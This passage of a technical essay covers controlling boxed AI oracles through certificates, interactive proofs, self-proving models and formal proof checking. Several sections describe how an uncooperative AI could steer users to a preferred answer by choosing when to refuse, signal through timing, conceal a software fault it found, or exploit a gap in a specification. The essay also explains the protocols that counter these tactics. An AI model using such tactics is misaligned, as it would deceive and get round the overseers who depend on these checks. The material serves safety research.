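| Is there a solution beginning 00? | No | Nothing, because there is no certificate to check |
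| Is there a solution beginning 010? | Yes | 010 satisfies every clause |

If the "no" in the second row is correct, the second digit must be 1. Here anyone can see that the "no" is correct, because 00 makes the first clause false. With a million variables, nobody could see this, and the users' only evidence would be the AI's failure to submit a solution.

An uncooperative AI can exploit this. Suppose it knows about 010 but sends nothing in reply to the first question. The users conclude that every solution begins with 1, so they ask about 10. The AI submits 101 and the checker outputs 1. The users then ask about 100 and correctly get a 0, so they settle on 101. That string satisfies all three clauses and passes every check the users can make, but it isn't the solution they asked for, so the AI has regained its one bit of choice by staying silent once.

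The same tactic works on a problem of any size. An AI that favours one certificate can submit it whenever it fits the question and submit nothing when it doesn't. Every "yes" is then genuine, and the questions lead the users to that certificate. Against such an AI, discarding the certificate and then extracting it through the questions gives no more protection than reading it directly.

### Three ways to deal with a false "no"

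Fischer's solution is to make the AI prove the "no" as well, by having the verifier ask it random questions. Researchers are still adapting this method to AI in work such as *How to Avoid Debate* (2026). If the users could confirm every "no" in the extraction, the AI could no longer steer them to a different certificate, only stop them from finishing.

Christiano relied on incentives instead. He imagined superhuman and possibly hostile AIs, which he called genies, each sitting behind a filter that reports only whether the genie found a valid proof. The users put each question to a different genie. They ask the first whether there is a proof of length 1, the next whether there is one of length 2, and so on. Once some genie succeeds, perhaps at length 10,000,000, they ask further genies how the proof begins. Each genie's survival depends on the filter reporting success, which requires a valid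 proof, so a genie that cares about its survival above all else should submit a proof if it can find one.

Christiano called his procedure very inefficient. Fischer shortens the search for the certificate's length by asking whether there is a certificate shorter than n bits and repeatedly halving the range. For certificates of up to ten million bits, this takes about 24 questions instead of up to ten million. After that, the users still need about one question for each bit.

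Christiano's method yields the shortest, alphabetically earliest proof the genies could find, which might not be the earliest that exists. It also fails if a genie would sacrifice itself to help a later one escape. Christiano thought it would be far easier to give an AI the right incentive here than to give it good values. That may be true, but the scheme still requires people to know what the AI wants, and certificates were appealing because they removed that requirement.

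Sarma and Hay list a related precaution, resetting an oracle after each question so that it can't carry out a long plan to manipulate its users. Resetting would stop an AI from remembering its earlier refusals, but separate copies could still favour the same certificate, since each could work out its favourite from the original problem.

The LessWrong post *Gatekeeper variation* describes the third approach, which is to ask only questions that cannot have two valid answers. People submit each problem with a formal proof that it belongs to UP, the part of NP in which every "yes" has exactly one certificate. A program called the gatekeeper verifies this proof before passing the problem to the AI. If the AI returns the certificate, the gatekeeper checks it and gives the users the whole certificate.

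For example, if people ask which primes, in increasing order, multiply to give 8,051, the only right answer is 83 and 97. The gatekeeper can multiply them and use a known fast test to confirm that both are prime. The AI can refuse to answer, but refusing can't lead anyone to a different list of factors.

This seems the cleanest of the three approaches when people can use it, because they establish that there is only one answer before involving the AI. Often they can't do this. The three-clause formula has two solutions, so the gatekeeper would reject it. People could add a fourth clause, "not x1", which leaves only 010, but that works because they can already see both solutions. With a large formula, they might not know which clause to add or how to prove that only one solution remained. The gatekeeper would also reject a request for any proof of a theorem, since anyone can pad a proof to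 make another. It is therefore most useful for problems whose mathematical structure guarantees a single answer.

### The provability oracle as a satisfiability solver

Computer scientists call the problem in the three-clause example *satisfiability*, or SAT. Existing programs solve very large cases. Rushby (2006), in *SMT, PCE, and SAVH*, describes the task as finding a solution with a million variables and a million clauses, and calls the solvers "amazingly fast in practice (most of the time)".

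Rushby's small example has five variables and four clauses: (A or B), (C or D), E, and (not A or not D or not E). He gives a solution in which A, C and E are true, D is false, and B can be true or false. There are five solutions in total, and an ordinary solver returns whichever one it finds first. Nobody worries about this, because the solver has no goal that one solution would serve better than another.

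Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, has a copy of the dialogue titled *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*. A reader commented there that Alice's box is equivalent to a good SAT solver, up to a constant factor.

To turn a question about proofs into a SAT problem, people set a limit on the length of the proof, then write a formula with variables for the symbol at each position and for each step the checker takes. The clauses require every step to follow the checker's rules and the last step to accept, so the formula has a solution exactly when there is a proof within the limit. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that a translation like this exists for every problem in NP. A SAT problem can also be turned into a question about proofs, because "This formula has a solution" is a mathematical statement that anyone who has a solution can prove by checking each clause.

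The limit on proof length is essential. The LessWrong post *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know* considers an oracle that can determine whether a statement has a proof of any length from the Peano axioms, the usual axioms for whole numbers. Someone with a halting oracle could build this by writing a program that goes through every possible proof and stops if it finds one for the statement, then asking the halting oracle whether the program ever stops. An oracle for provability would also settle the halting problem, assuming that the axioms prove no false claims about halting, because the record of a halting program's run can serve as the basis of a proof that it halts.

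So no real AI could be a provability oracle in the full sense. The AI in Alice's box could find only proofs short enough for it to write down and for the verifier to read.

In the exchange that followed on Arbital, one comment suggested that many readers would find it easier to imagine knowing a theorem is true without seeing the proof than knowing a formula has a solution without seeing the solution. The reply was that it hardly matters whether people see the solution, because an AI that sometimes declines to answer can cause trouble either way. If the AI always does its best, the reply continued, people can recover the solution digit by digit by asking whether there is one that starts with 1, or with 0.

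This reply is right about anyone who plans to extract the whole solution, since an AI can steer them to whichever solution it likes by choosing when to refuse. It seems less convincing for someone who asks a single question and stops. By refusing, the AI can only turn one 1 into a 0, whereas if it could send the proof itself, it could include a message thousands of characters long.

### What a 1 or a 0 establishes

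If the checker is correct, a 1 means that a certificate exists and that the answer is "yes". This is true even if the AI is hostile or found the certificate by luck. For Alice's box, a 1 means that the theorem follows from the axioms of ZF. The 1 gives no information about why the theorem is true or which other theorems might be worth asking about.

A 0 means only that the checker did not receive a valid certificate. There are three possible reasons:

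- The right answer is "no", so there was no certificate to find.
- A certificate exists, but the AI failed to find it.
- The AI found a certificate and declined to submit it.

The bit is the same in all three cases. The AI controls the output completely if a certificate exists and it has found it, but has no control if none exists. The AI might also send a signal by answering early or late, so Fischer would set a deadline, treat a late answer as a failure and release nothing before the deadline. Over many questions, a pattern of refusals could influence what people ask next, and Fischer considered this a potentially fatal problem for the whole approach.

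With theorems, people can sometimes learn more by also asking for a proof of the opposite claim. Alice suggests asking whether ZF proves the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved claim closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. If the box returned 0, she could ask it to prove that the hypothesis is false. A 1 would settle the question and explain the earlier 0, since consistent axioms can't prove both the hypothesis and its negation. If the box returned 0 again, she would know little more than before. The AI might have failed twice or refused twice, or the axioms might not settle the hypothesis either way.

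For most other problems in NP, there is no known way to give a short certificate for the answer "no". Suppose people ask whether any input of up to 1,000 characters makes a piece of software crash within a million steps. If the box returns 1, they know that the software has a fault, because the checker has run it on an input that made it crash. If they want to use the software in an aircraft, they are hoping for a 0, but they would also get a 0 if the AI had found the fault and not reported it.

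## Questioning a stronger prover until a lie is likely to show

For a very large class of problems, an AI could convince its users that a 0, meaning "no", is correct by answering a series of random questions, even if there is no known short certificate for that answer. Computer scientists call this exchange an *interactive proof*. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and László Babai proposed a similar one the same year. The verifier never becomes completely certain, but it can make the chance of accepting a false claim arbitrarily small.

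### Two wallets and two graphs

Carlson (2021), in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, borrows an example from a textbook by Sanjeev Arora and Boaz Barak. The verifier can't tell red from green. The prover claims that two wallets that look identical to her are different colours. She holds them behind her back, decides at random whether to switch them, then shows them again and asks which is red. If the wallets are different colours, a prover with normal sight is right every time. If they are the same colour, he can only guess whether she switched them, and his chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

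The same idea works in mathematics. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and two graphs count as the same if relabelling the points of one gives the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points, six lines and two lines at every point, but they are different graphs because the hexagon is in one piece. If two large graphs are the same, the relabelling is a certificate. Nobody knows a type of short certificate that would always show that two graphs are different.

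A strong prover can still convince a verifier that they are different:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The verifier relabels the points of that graph in a random order and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover replies with the graph it thinks the verifier chose.
4. The verifier rejects the claim if the reply is wrong, and otherwise repeats the test with a new coin toss.

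If the graphs are different, the prover can always tell which one was relabelled. If they are the same, a relabelled version is equally likely to have come from either, so even an infinitely intelligent prover can only guess.

The protocol depends on the coin toss being secret and fair. A prover that could see the coin would give 20 right replies even if the two graphs were identical. If the verifier chose the first graph 70% of the time, a prover that always named the first graph would have about a one in 1,250 chance of passing 20 rounds, instead of one in a million.

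The verifier already knows the right reply to each question because it made the choice itself. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) notes that a verifier that follows the rules therefore learns nothing from the conversation except that the claim is true. (A verifier that broke them, by sending a graph whose origin it didn't know, might learn something else.) This property is attractive in a boxed oracle because the AI can depart from the predetermined replies only by giving a wrong one, which makes the verifier reject.

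### Completeness and soundness

An interactive proof has to satisfy two conditions. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, state them roughly as follows:

- *Completeness*: there is an honest prover that always gets the verifier to accept a correct answer.
- *Soundness*: whatever the prover does, the verifier accepts an incorrect answer with a probability of at most *s*, the soundness error.

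Some definitions allow the honest prover to fail occasionally. The definition in Aaronson's lecture notes *Quantum Complexity Theory* (2008) requires the verifier to accept true claims more than two thirds of the time and false ones at most one third of the time. Repeating the protocol and taking a majority vote makes both kinds of error rare.

Soundness covers every prover, including one that has unlimited computing power and knows the verifier's program, whereas completeness requires only that one good prover exists. The probability comes entirely from the verifier's random coin flips, so a soundness error of one in a million limits the chance of accepting any false claim, however carefully the prover chose it. A record of 300 correct answers gives a much weaker guarantee because it can't rule out a planted error.

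### The sum-check protocol in numbers

In many interactive proofs, the verifier checks a claim about a huge sum without adding it up. A small case shows how. Take

p(x1, x2, x3) = x1x2 + 2x2x3 + x1

and add its values over all eight ways of setting the three variables to 0 or 1. The first term contributes 2 in total, the second 4 and the third 4, so the sum is 10. The prover claims this total, and the verifier wants to confirm it by evaluating p only once.

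Both sides calculate modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101, so 104 becomes 3. The protocol requires a prime modulus, and 101 is prime.

In the first round, the prover leaves x1 as an unknown X and adds up the results for the four settings of x2 and x3. The first term gives 2X, the second 2 and the third 4X, so the prover sends 6X + 2. The verifier checks that the values at X = 0 and X = 1, which are 2 and 8, add up to 10. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 17, and announces it. At X = 17, 6X + 2 equals 104, which is 3 modulo 101.

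The prover now has to show that the remaining sum, with x1 fixed at 17, is 3. It leaves x2 as the unknown, adds over x3 and sends 36X + 34. The process continues in the same way:

| Round | Honest prover sends | Values at 0 and 1 add up to | Random number | Value there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6X + 2 | 2 + 8 = 10 | 17 | 104, or 3 |
| 2 | 36X + 34 | 34 + 70 = 104, or 3 | 50 | 1,834, or 16 |
| 3 | 100X + 59 | 59 + 159 = 218, or 16 | 8 | 859, or 51 |

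Finally, the verifier puts 17, 50 and 8 into the original formula and gets 850 + 800 + 17 = 1,667, which also reduces to 51, so it accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 11. It can't send 6X + 2, because the verifier would see that the values add up to 10. It has to send a false line, such as 7X + 2:

| Round | Lying prover sends | Values at 0 and 1 add up to | Random number | Value there |
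|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7X + 2 | 2 + 9 = 11 | 17 | 121, or 20 |
| 2 | 37X + 42 | 42 + 79 = 121, or 20 | 50 | 1,892, or 74 |
| 3 | 57X + 59 | 59 + 116 = 175, or 74 | 8 | 515, or 10 |

The lying prover passes the check in every round, but the verifier's own calculation at the end gives 51 instead of 10, so the verifier rejects the claim.

The prover could have escaped detection if the verifier had picked 0 in the first round, because the false line 7X + 2 and the true line 6X + 2 have the same value at X = 0. The prover would then have had a true claim to defend and could have answered honestly from then on. Two different lines agree at no more than one of the 101 possible values, so the chance of such a pick is at most 1/101 in each round and at most 3/101, or about 3%, over three rounds. If the verifier never makes such a pick, the prover is still defending a false value at the end, and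 the final calculation exposes it.

The verifier can announce each random number openly, but only after the prover has committed to a line. If the prover had known that 17 was coming, it could have sent 58X + 27. The values of this line at 0 and 1 add up to 112, which counts as 11, and its value at 17 is 3, the same as the true line's, so the lie would certainly have got through. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, calls protocols with openly announced random choices *public-coin* and those in which the choices stay secret, as in the graph example, *private-coin*.

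A soundness error of 3% is too high for most purposes, but it is easy to reduce. Using the prime 1,000,003 instead of 101 lowers it to about three in a million. Alternatively, the verifier could run the protocol five times with fresh random numbers and accept only if every run succeeds. The chance that a false claim is accepted would then be less than one in 40 million.

The prime must also be larger than any possible sum. Modulo 101, a claim of 111 is the same as a claim of 10, so the verifier must refuse claims above 100.

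The protocol saves the verifier almost no work with three variables, but with 100 variables it replaces checking about 10^30 inputs with 100 rounds and one evaluation of the formula. The prime must be large enough to make an undetected lie unlikely. A prime of 101 would give a useless bound of 100/101 on the chance of missing a lie, while the 39-digit prime 2^127 − 1 would give a bound of less than one in 10^36.

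### Proving that there is no solution

The same protocol can prove that a logical formula has no solution. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan discovered how to do this by turning the formula into arithmetic. For example, "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which is 0 when a and b are both 0 and 1 otherwise. Multiplying the clauses together gives a polynomial that is 1 for every solution and 0 for every other input, so its sum over all inputs is the number of solutions.

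For the formula (x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3) and (not x2 or not x3), the sum is 2, because the solutions are 010 and 101. If the users ask whether any solution begins with 00, the prover sets x1 and x2 to 0 and shows that the sum over x3 is 0. This proves that the answer is no, which the users would otherwise have to infer from the AI's silence.

Each variable in this formula appears in two clauses, so in a proof about the whole formula the prover sends curves containing X² instead of straight lines. Two different such curves can meet twice, which raises the bound from 3/101 to 6/101. In general, the soundness error of sum-check is at most nd/p for n variables, each raised to at most the power d, and a prime p.

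### Convincing us who wins at chess

In 1990, Adi Shamir extended the method much further when he announced his theorem that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems in which a fast verifier can confirm every "yes" answer by an interactive proof. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

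PSPACE includes many questions about games. White can force a win exactly when there is a move for White such that for every reply by Black there is a further move for White, and so on until White wins. The proof turns "for every" into multiplication, since a product of zeros and ones is 1 only if all of them are 1, and "there is" into a similar operation that gives 1 if at least one of them is 1.

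Each multiplication can double the highest power in the polynomial. After 50 multiplications, it could exceed 10^15, and the prover's messages would be too long for the verifier to read. But because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, replacing x² with x doesn't change the polynomial's value when x is 0 or 1. The prover can make this replacement after every step, and the verifier uses some extra rounds to check it. MIT's course notes *PSPACE versus IP from Sumcheck* use polynomials without higher powers in their proof for the standard PSPACE problem, deciding whether a formula built from "there is" and "for every" is true.

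Aaronson illustrated the theorem with chess in an October 2008 lecture. If a superintelligent alien came to Earth, he said, "it could convince us that White has the win in chess". People would transform chess into another game, about polynomials, in which one side's best strategy is to move at random. If the alien beat a random player at that game, people should accept that it could beat anybody at chess. The random player is the verifier, and the alien wins if its claims agree with the final calculation.

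Aaronson's blog post *The Fable of the Chessmaster* tells an earlier version of the story and credits it to the computer scientist Steven Rudich. A man with a grey beard claims to be God and beats Kasparov at chess. He then says that it is mathematically impossible for anyone to beat him when he plays White. A bystander objects that nobody could test this by playing, because there are more sequences of moves than atoms in the universe. But the crowd can become as confident as it likes by asking him a short series of random questions, each following from the last.

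The theorem is about games whose boards can be any size, not only 8 × 8. Yuen's *A visit from Alice and Bob*, a similar story about two strangers who answer impossibly hard questions, adds that the number of rounds in the game must have a reasonable limit. Without that limit, chess on very large boards is probably outside PSPACE.

A reader of the fable who signed as Andy D raised a different doubt. The opening position in chess might have a peculiar weakness that lets White win by a trick, so proving a win from there might not take a godlike player. He suggested asking for proofs about random positions in a game such as checkers on a large board. He credits Joan Feigenbaum and Fortnow with showing that the questions can come from a distribution for which anyone who can answer most of them can be used to answer all of them. Correct answers to such questions would be much better evidence of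 general ability than correct answers to questions from an ordinary pool.

The proof shows which player wins but not how to play. To find a winning move, people would have to ask for a proof about the position after each possible move, much as they would extract a certificate bit by bit.

### What a single prover can never prove

A prover with a halting oracle could not use it to prove anything outside PSPACE. For any verifier that runs quickly, an ordinary program could calculate how often the best possible prover would convince it. The program would go through every conversation the two might have, averaging over the verifier's coin tosses and choosing the prover's best reply at each point. This might take longer than the age of the universe, but it wouldn't need much memory, because the program could reuse the same space for each conversation.

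The calculation settles whether the claim is true, since the verifier usually accepts true claims and rejects false ones. So if a problem has an interactive proof, an ordinary program can solve it in a moderate amount of memory. No such program exists for the halting problem, so it has no interactive proof. This fits the argument that no finite test can identify a Turing oracle, because for any fast verifier, an ordinary program could work out the most convincing replies.

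### Several provers who can't talk to each other

Detectives question suspects separately because two people struggle to keep a false story consistent when neither knows what the other was asked. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) reports that the inventors of proofs with several provers had this comparison in mind.

Suppose two provers claim that a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match. The verifier picks a random pair of neighbouring countries and asks the first prover for both colours. It asks the second prover for the colour of one of the two, chosen at random. It rejects if the first prover gives both countries the same colour or if the two provers disagree.

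If no such colouring exists, any plan the second prover follows gives the same colour to at least one pair of neighbours. When the verifier picks that pair, the first prover must either name two equal colours or contradict the plan on at least one country, and the verifier has at least a one-in-two chance of asking the second prover about that country. With 294 pairs of neighbours, the verifier has at least a 1/588 chance of catching the lie in each round, and would catch it 95% of the time in about 1,800 rounds.

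The method is useful when the certificate is too long to read, unlike the colouring of a map with 100 countries, which the verifier could read in full. Babai, Fortnow and Carsten Lund showed how to write a long certificate in terms of polynomials, so that any error affects a large part of the certificate and a few questions are likely to reveal the error. They proved that MIP = NEXP. MIP is the class of problems that a fast verifier can check with several separated provers, and NEXP is the class in which a "yes" has a certificate that may be exponentially long. According to *On the works of Avi Wigderson*, two provers can show that a computation of T steps is correct using messages whose length grows only as a power of log T, which is 100 for a computation of 2^100 steps.

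Carlson suggests applying this to AI by starting several identical systems under different conditions and comparing their answers. Soundness holds even if identical systems might arrive at the same plan, because the theorem already lets the provers agree on any plan in advance. But once the questions begin, neither prover may learn anything about what the verifier asked the other, whether through shared memory, the timing of replies or the verifier itself.

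The provers might also share quantum entanglement, a link between particles that makes measurements on them agree more closely than any plan made in advance could. It can't carry messages, so putting the provers in separate rooms doesn't remove it. Aaronson's notes cite examples from 2004 of protocols that are sound against ordinary provers but not entangled ones.

Entanglement also lets honest provers prove more, if the verifier uses a protocol designed for it. In 2008 Aaronson told his students that nobody knew an upper limit on what such provers could prove. Zhengfeng Ji and four colleagues found the exact limit in 2020, and it was far higher than most people had expected. They proved that MIP* = RE. The asterisk stands for entanglement, and RE is the class of problems for which an ordinary program eventually confirms every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no".

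The halting problem is in RE, so two entangled provers could convince a fast verifier that a program halts, even if nobody could ever run it to the end. But they could not do the same for every program that never halts, because an ordinary program could then solve the halting problem by searching for a convincing strategy for the provers. For much the same reason, no verifier has certificates for all programs that never halt. There is also no computable limit on how much entanglement the honest provers need, so the method seems impractical.

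### Putting the prover in a box

Simon Fischer proposed using an interactive proof to control a boxed AI. In his *IP-Oracle* design, the AI is the prover and communicates only with a verifier that people have made as free of bugs as they can. The verifier releases only its verdict. The verdict is therefore predetermined, apart from the tiny chance that the verifier accepts something false.

The IP-Oracle can in principle answer any question in PSPACE, including the questions users would ask to extract a certificate bit by bit. Fischer hoped people could use it to design molecular machines, if somebody could specify mathematically what the machines should do. He also suggested asking it for better interactive proofs.

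Carlson wants to prove something more ambitious, that the AI itself is safe. One of the paper's schemes assigns a prime number to every axiom and rule in the system that controls the AI's behaviour. Each permitted behaviour is then a product of those primes. If the primes were 2, 3 and 5, a behaviour numbered 30 would be permitted, but one numbered 77 would not, because 77 is 7 × 11. Checking this takes only division. But division can't show whether the number 30 accurately describes what the AI is about to do, and an interactive proof can't either unless somebody has first defined exactly what counts as an accurate description.

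Another scheme would detect tampering with the control system by turning an approved copy and the current copy into polynomials and comparing their values at random points. The mathematics is sound for the restricted kind of program Carlson considers, and it resembles the final step of sum-check. But in the procedure as written, the prover evaluates both polynomials, so a dishonest prover could report equal values. The verifier should evaluate them itself, which it can do quickly.

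Carlson admits that the field has no precise definition of "safety" and that people can't generally state ethical axioms precisely at present. Without precise definitions and axioms, an error probability of 2^−100 applies only to the mathematical statement being tested.

### How much extra work the prover has to do

A machine that can solve a problem may still be unable to prove its answer in this way. In the three-variable example, the prover adds up at most eight values. With 100 variables, it would have to add up about 10^30 values using the straightforward method. A SAT solver can sometimes show in seconds that a formula with 100 variables has no solution, because it rules out large groups of inputs at once. But a sum-check prover also has to give the right sums when variables have values such as 17 and 50, and shortcuts that assume every variable is true or false generally don't work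 there.

Fischer thought the IP-Oracle might fail because proving an answer could take far longer than finding it. Shamir's proof shows that the prover needs only a moderate amount of memory, but Fischer remarked that this doesn't limit its work much. If proving an answer took a billion times as long as finding it, a careful team would be at a severe disadvantage against a team that just read the answer.

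Since the 2000s, researchers have been building *doubly efficient* proofs, in which the honest prover does only moderately more work than it takes to solve the problem. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest general result. It covers every problem in PSPACE that a program can solve in time T, as long as T is no more than about n^(log n) for a question of length n. The prover's time is at most a fixed power of T, and the verifier's is at most a fixed power of n. For a question of 1,000 symbols, n^(log n) is about 10^30, far below 2^1000, which has 302 digits, so the result does not reach the hardest problems in PSPACE. A fixed power of T can also be much larger than T. For example, the square of a trillion steps is 10^24 steps.

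The extra work can be much smaller when the computation already has a convenient form. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) reports that the extra work in two earlier protocols is a constant factor or a factor that grows with the logarithm of the computation's size. Working software has begun to use such methods. *iSMC* (2026) presents a model checker that certifies its results interactively. A model checker is a program that works out whether a design can ever reach a forbidden state.

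People could also accept a weaker guarantee. An *argument* is like an interactive proof except that it is sound only against provers with limited computing power, usually because a cheating prover would have to break some cryptography. Rothblum (2026) constructs an efficient argument for computations that use limited memory, and the verifier's work hardly grows with the length of the computation. Using an argument seems sensible for checking a cloud computing company. It is less attractive for checking an AI that might be far better at mathematics than the people who chose the cryptography. An ordinary interactive proof remains sound however capable the AI is.

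### Questions that depend on human judgement

Shamir's theorem applies to questions with an exact mathematical description. Many questions people want to ask an AI depend on human judgement, such as whether every passage of a long contract is acceptable. *How to Avoid Debate* models the people as a black box that the computation consults. The theorem doesn't carry over to this case, because its proof converts the whole computation into a polynomial, and a black box has no available description to convert.

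No cleverer protocol could handle all such cases. For example, if the question is whether the number of acceptable passages is even, changing one judgement reverses the answer, so the verifier would have to check every judgement. One response is to have two AIs argue before a human judge, but *How to Avoid Debate* shows that a single prover is enough if the computation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgements change.

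The prover supplies the questions and answers that the computation would have used, and the verifier asks people about a random selection. If changing 1% of the answers can't affect the result, a prover must falsify more than 1% of them to change it, and 300 random checks would find a false one about 95% of the time. The verifier must also check that the prover wrote down the right questions. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover first sends a checksum, a short number calculated from its whole list, so that it can't alter the list during the checks.

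*How to Avoid Debate* argues that people can often make a task robust by asking several judges and taking the majority view. This protects against one judge's mistake but doesn't help much with the contract. Suppose the contract has 1,000 passages, five judges assess each one, and a single bad passage makes the whole contract unacceptable. Changing three of the 5,000 judgements would hide that passage, so the verifier would need well over 1,000 checks to have a good chance of noticing. The method seems better suited to questions about overall quality than to questions where one flaw makes the whole thing unacceptable.

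*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) applies a similar idea to claims about an AI model's average behaviour, such as how often its output is harmless. An auditor working alone needs on the order of 10,000 evaluations to measure this to within one percentage point. With help from the model's owner, who might be lying, the auditor needs on the order of 100. In the simplest version, the owner labels the full sample and the auditor rechecks a random part of it. If the inputs come from real use, the auditor still has to collect about 10,000 of them, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can generally avoid this.

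They also allow for honest disagreement about what counts as harmful. If the auditor wants to detect a difference of five percentage points and the two sides' scores differ by two points on average, the usable difference shrinks to one point, because the disagreement is subtracted twice. If the average disagreement is 2.5 points or more, the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also covers only the average, so a model could give a harmful answer to one rare question and still pass the audit.

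### Models trained to prove their own answers

An AI that can solve a problem may not be able to prove its answer to a verifier. In *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (NeurIPS 2025), Amit and colleagues propose training it to do both. They imagine a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra tests, but he can't tell from this whether 42 is right. A *self-proving model* would give the answer and then prove it to a verifier that people had written by hand and proved to be sound.

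Amit and colleagues define a model's *verifiability* as the probability that it gives an answer and the verifier accepts the proof. If verifiability is 96% and the soundness error is 1%, the model must be right at least 95% of the time. The 95% is an average over questions, but soundness holds for each question separately. If the verifier rejects a proof, Bob can try again, but it will rarely accept a proof of a wrong answer.

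They describe two ways to train such a model. In *transcript learning*, the model imitates records of conversations in which an honest prover convinced the verifier. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model holds its own conversations with the verifier, and training adjusts it only when the verifier accepts. A model that never convinces the verifier would never learn this way, so they suggest starting with transcript learning. The transcripts must come from an efficient honest prover or from choosing solutions first and building questions around them. Neither source is guaranteed to be available for problems that nobody can yet solve.

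The experiment used a simple arithmetic task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 24 and 90, the answer is 6, and the numbers 4 and −1 are enough to prove it. Since 4 × 24 − 1 × 90 = 6, any number that divides both 24 and 90 must also divide 6, so it can't be larger than 6. The verifier only has to check this equation and confirm that 6 divides both numbers. Paper Notes' *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, an online summary of the research, reports a best verifiability of 96%, for a model trained on annotated transcripts.

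That is a good result for an early test, but greatest common divisors are easy to compute, and this proof needs neither interaction nor randomness. The result is evidence that a model can learn to write proofs, but much weaker evidence that a model could learn to act as the prover in a long sum-check protocol, where one wrong number in any round would probably make the verifier reject a true answer.

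Other researchers train the verifier as well as the prover. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies such verifiers, which might handle tasks for which nobody can write a checking program. But nobody can determine a trained verifier's soundness error from its design, as Amit and colleagues expect people to do with a handwritten one, so a prover might find false claims that the verifier reliably accepts.

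*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier who carries out every check exactly, while a person reviewing a model's answer may make mistakes. In the sum-check example, a tired person who skipped the final calculation would have accepted 11, because the lying prover's numbers were consistent in all three rounds.

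## Writing the question and trusting the checker

A certificate or an interactive proof can confirm only the exact statement as written. If that statement doesn't match what people meant, or the checking program has a fault, they can end up with a useless answer that has passed every check. So users depend on people to get both the *specification*, which is the exact formal statement of what counts as a correct answer, and the checker right. Mathematicians gained a lot of experience with both in 2026, when AI systems began producing research papers faster than anyone could read them.

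### How a proof assistant works

A *proof assistant* is a program that lets people write mathematics in a formal language and checks each step of their proofs. OpenAI publishes many of its models' proofs in the language of the proof assistant Lean.

Most of Lean helps people find proofs. Only a small part, the *kernel*, decides whether a finished proof is valid, by rechecking every step. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* put the kernel at a couple of thousand lines of code. An AI working with Lean usually proposes one step at a time. Lean carries out the step and returns either an error or a list of what is left to prove, which the AI uses to choose its next step. Nobody has to trust the AI or the search, because the kernel applies the same rules wherever a proof comes from and, if it is correct, rejects every invalid proof, whether the flaw is a mistake or a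 trick.

In 2017 Sarma and Hay wrote that constructing a proof in such a system was often harder than the most rigorous pure mathematics. People mainly used proof assistants to check hardware and critical software, where a mistake could be very expensive. AI has since made formal proofs much cheaper. By January 2026, according to the lecture notes, an AI prover called Aleph had solved 668 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems written in Lean. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten open problems. Finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in computing at OpenAI's prices, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each one.

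The kernel compares a proof with a formal statement. It can't compare the statement with what its author had in mind.

### A theorem that doesn't mean what its name suggests

The lecture notes give a small example. Suppose somebody wants to prove that every prime number greater than 2 is odd. A faithful version in Lean is

`∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → 2 < p → Odd p`

which means that for every natural number p, if p is prime and greater than 2, then p is odd. Now compare this:

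`theorem primes_are_odd (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : p = 4) : Odd p`

The assumptions, in brackets, are that p is a natural number, p is prime and p equals 4. The conclusion is that p is odd. Lean accepts a very short proof because 4 isn't prime, so no number meets all the assumptions and the conclusion can have no exceptions. Logicians call such a theorem *vacuous*. The theorem's name is only a label and doesn't affect the kernel's check.

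People can expose the problem by trying to use the theorem. To conclude from it that 7 is odd, they would have to prove that 7 equals 4. So it is sensible to ask for at least one example that meets all the assumptions before relying on a theorem. But assumptions can contradict each other for reasons that nobody has discovered. In 1990, a theorem that assumed a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem might have looked meaningful. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, showed that any such theorem was vacuous.

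A statement can also leave out a requirement. Suppose people ask an AI for a program that sorts lists, and their specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because they forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A human programmer would probably never exploit the gap, so it might go unnoticed for years, but an AI rewarded for passing the check could easily find it.

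Other errors come from the formal language itself. Lean's mathematical library gives every division a value, including division by zero, which it defines as 0. This makes it easy to prove in Lean that some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0, because x = 0 does, although no such number exists in ordinary mathematics. The library also sets log 0 to 0. The lecture notes describe a project whose members ran into this when they tried to write the square root of x as exp(½ log x). The formula is right for positive x, but at x = 0 it becomes exp(0) in Lean, which is 1 instead of 0. They had to change their statement to use a different expression at zero.

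One way to check a formal statement, which the same project used, is to have a second AI translate it back into English and compare the result with the original. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) object in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the translation back may also be unfaithful, so somebody still has to check it.

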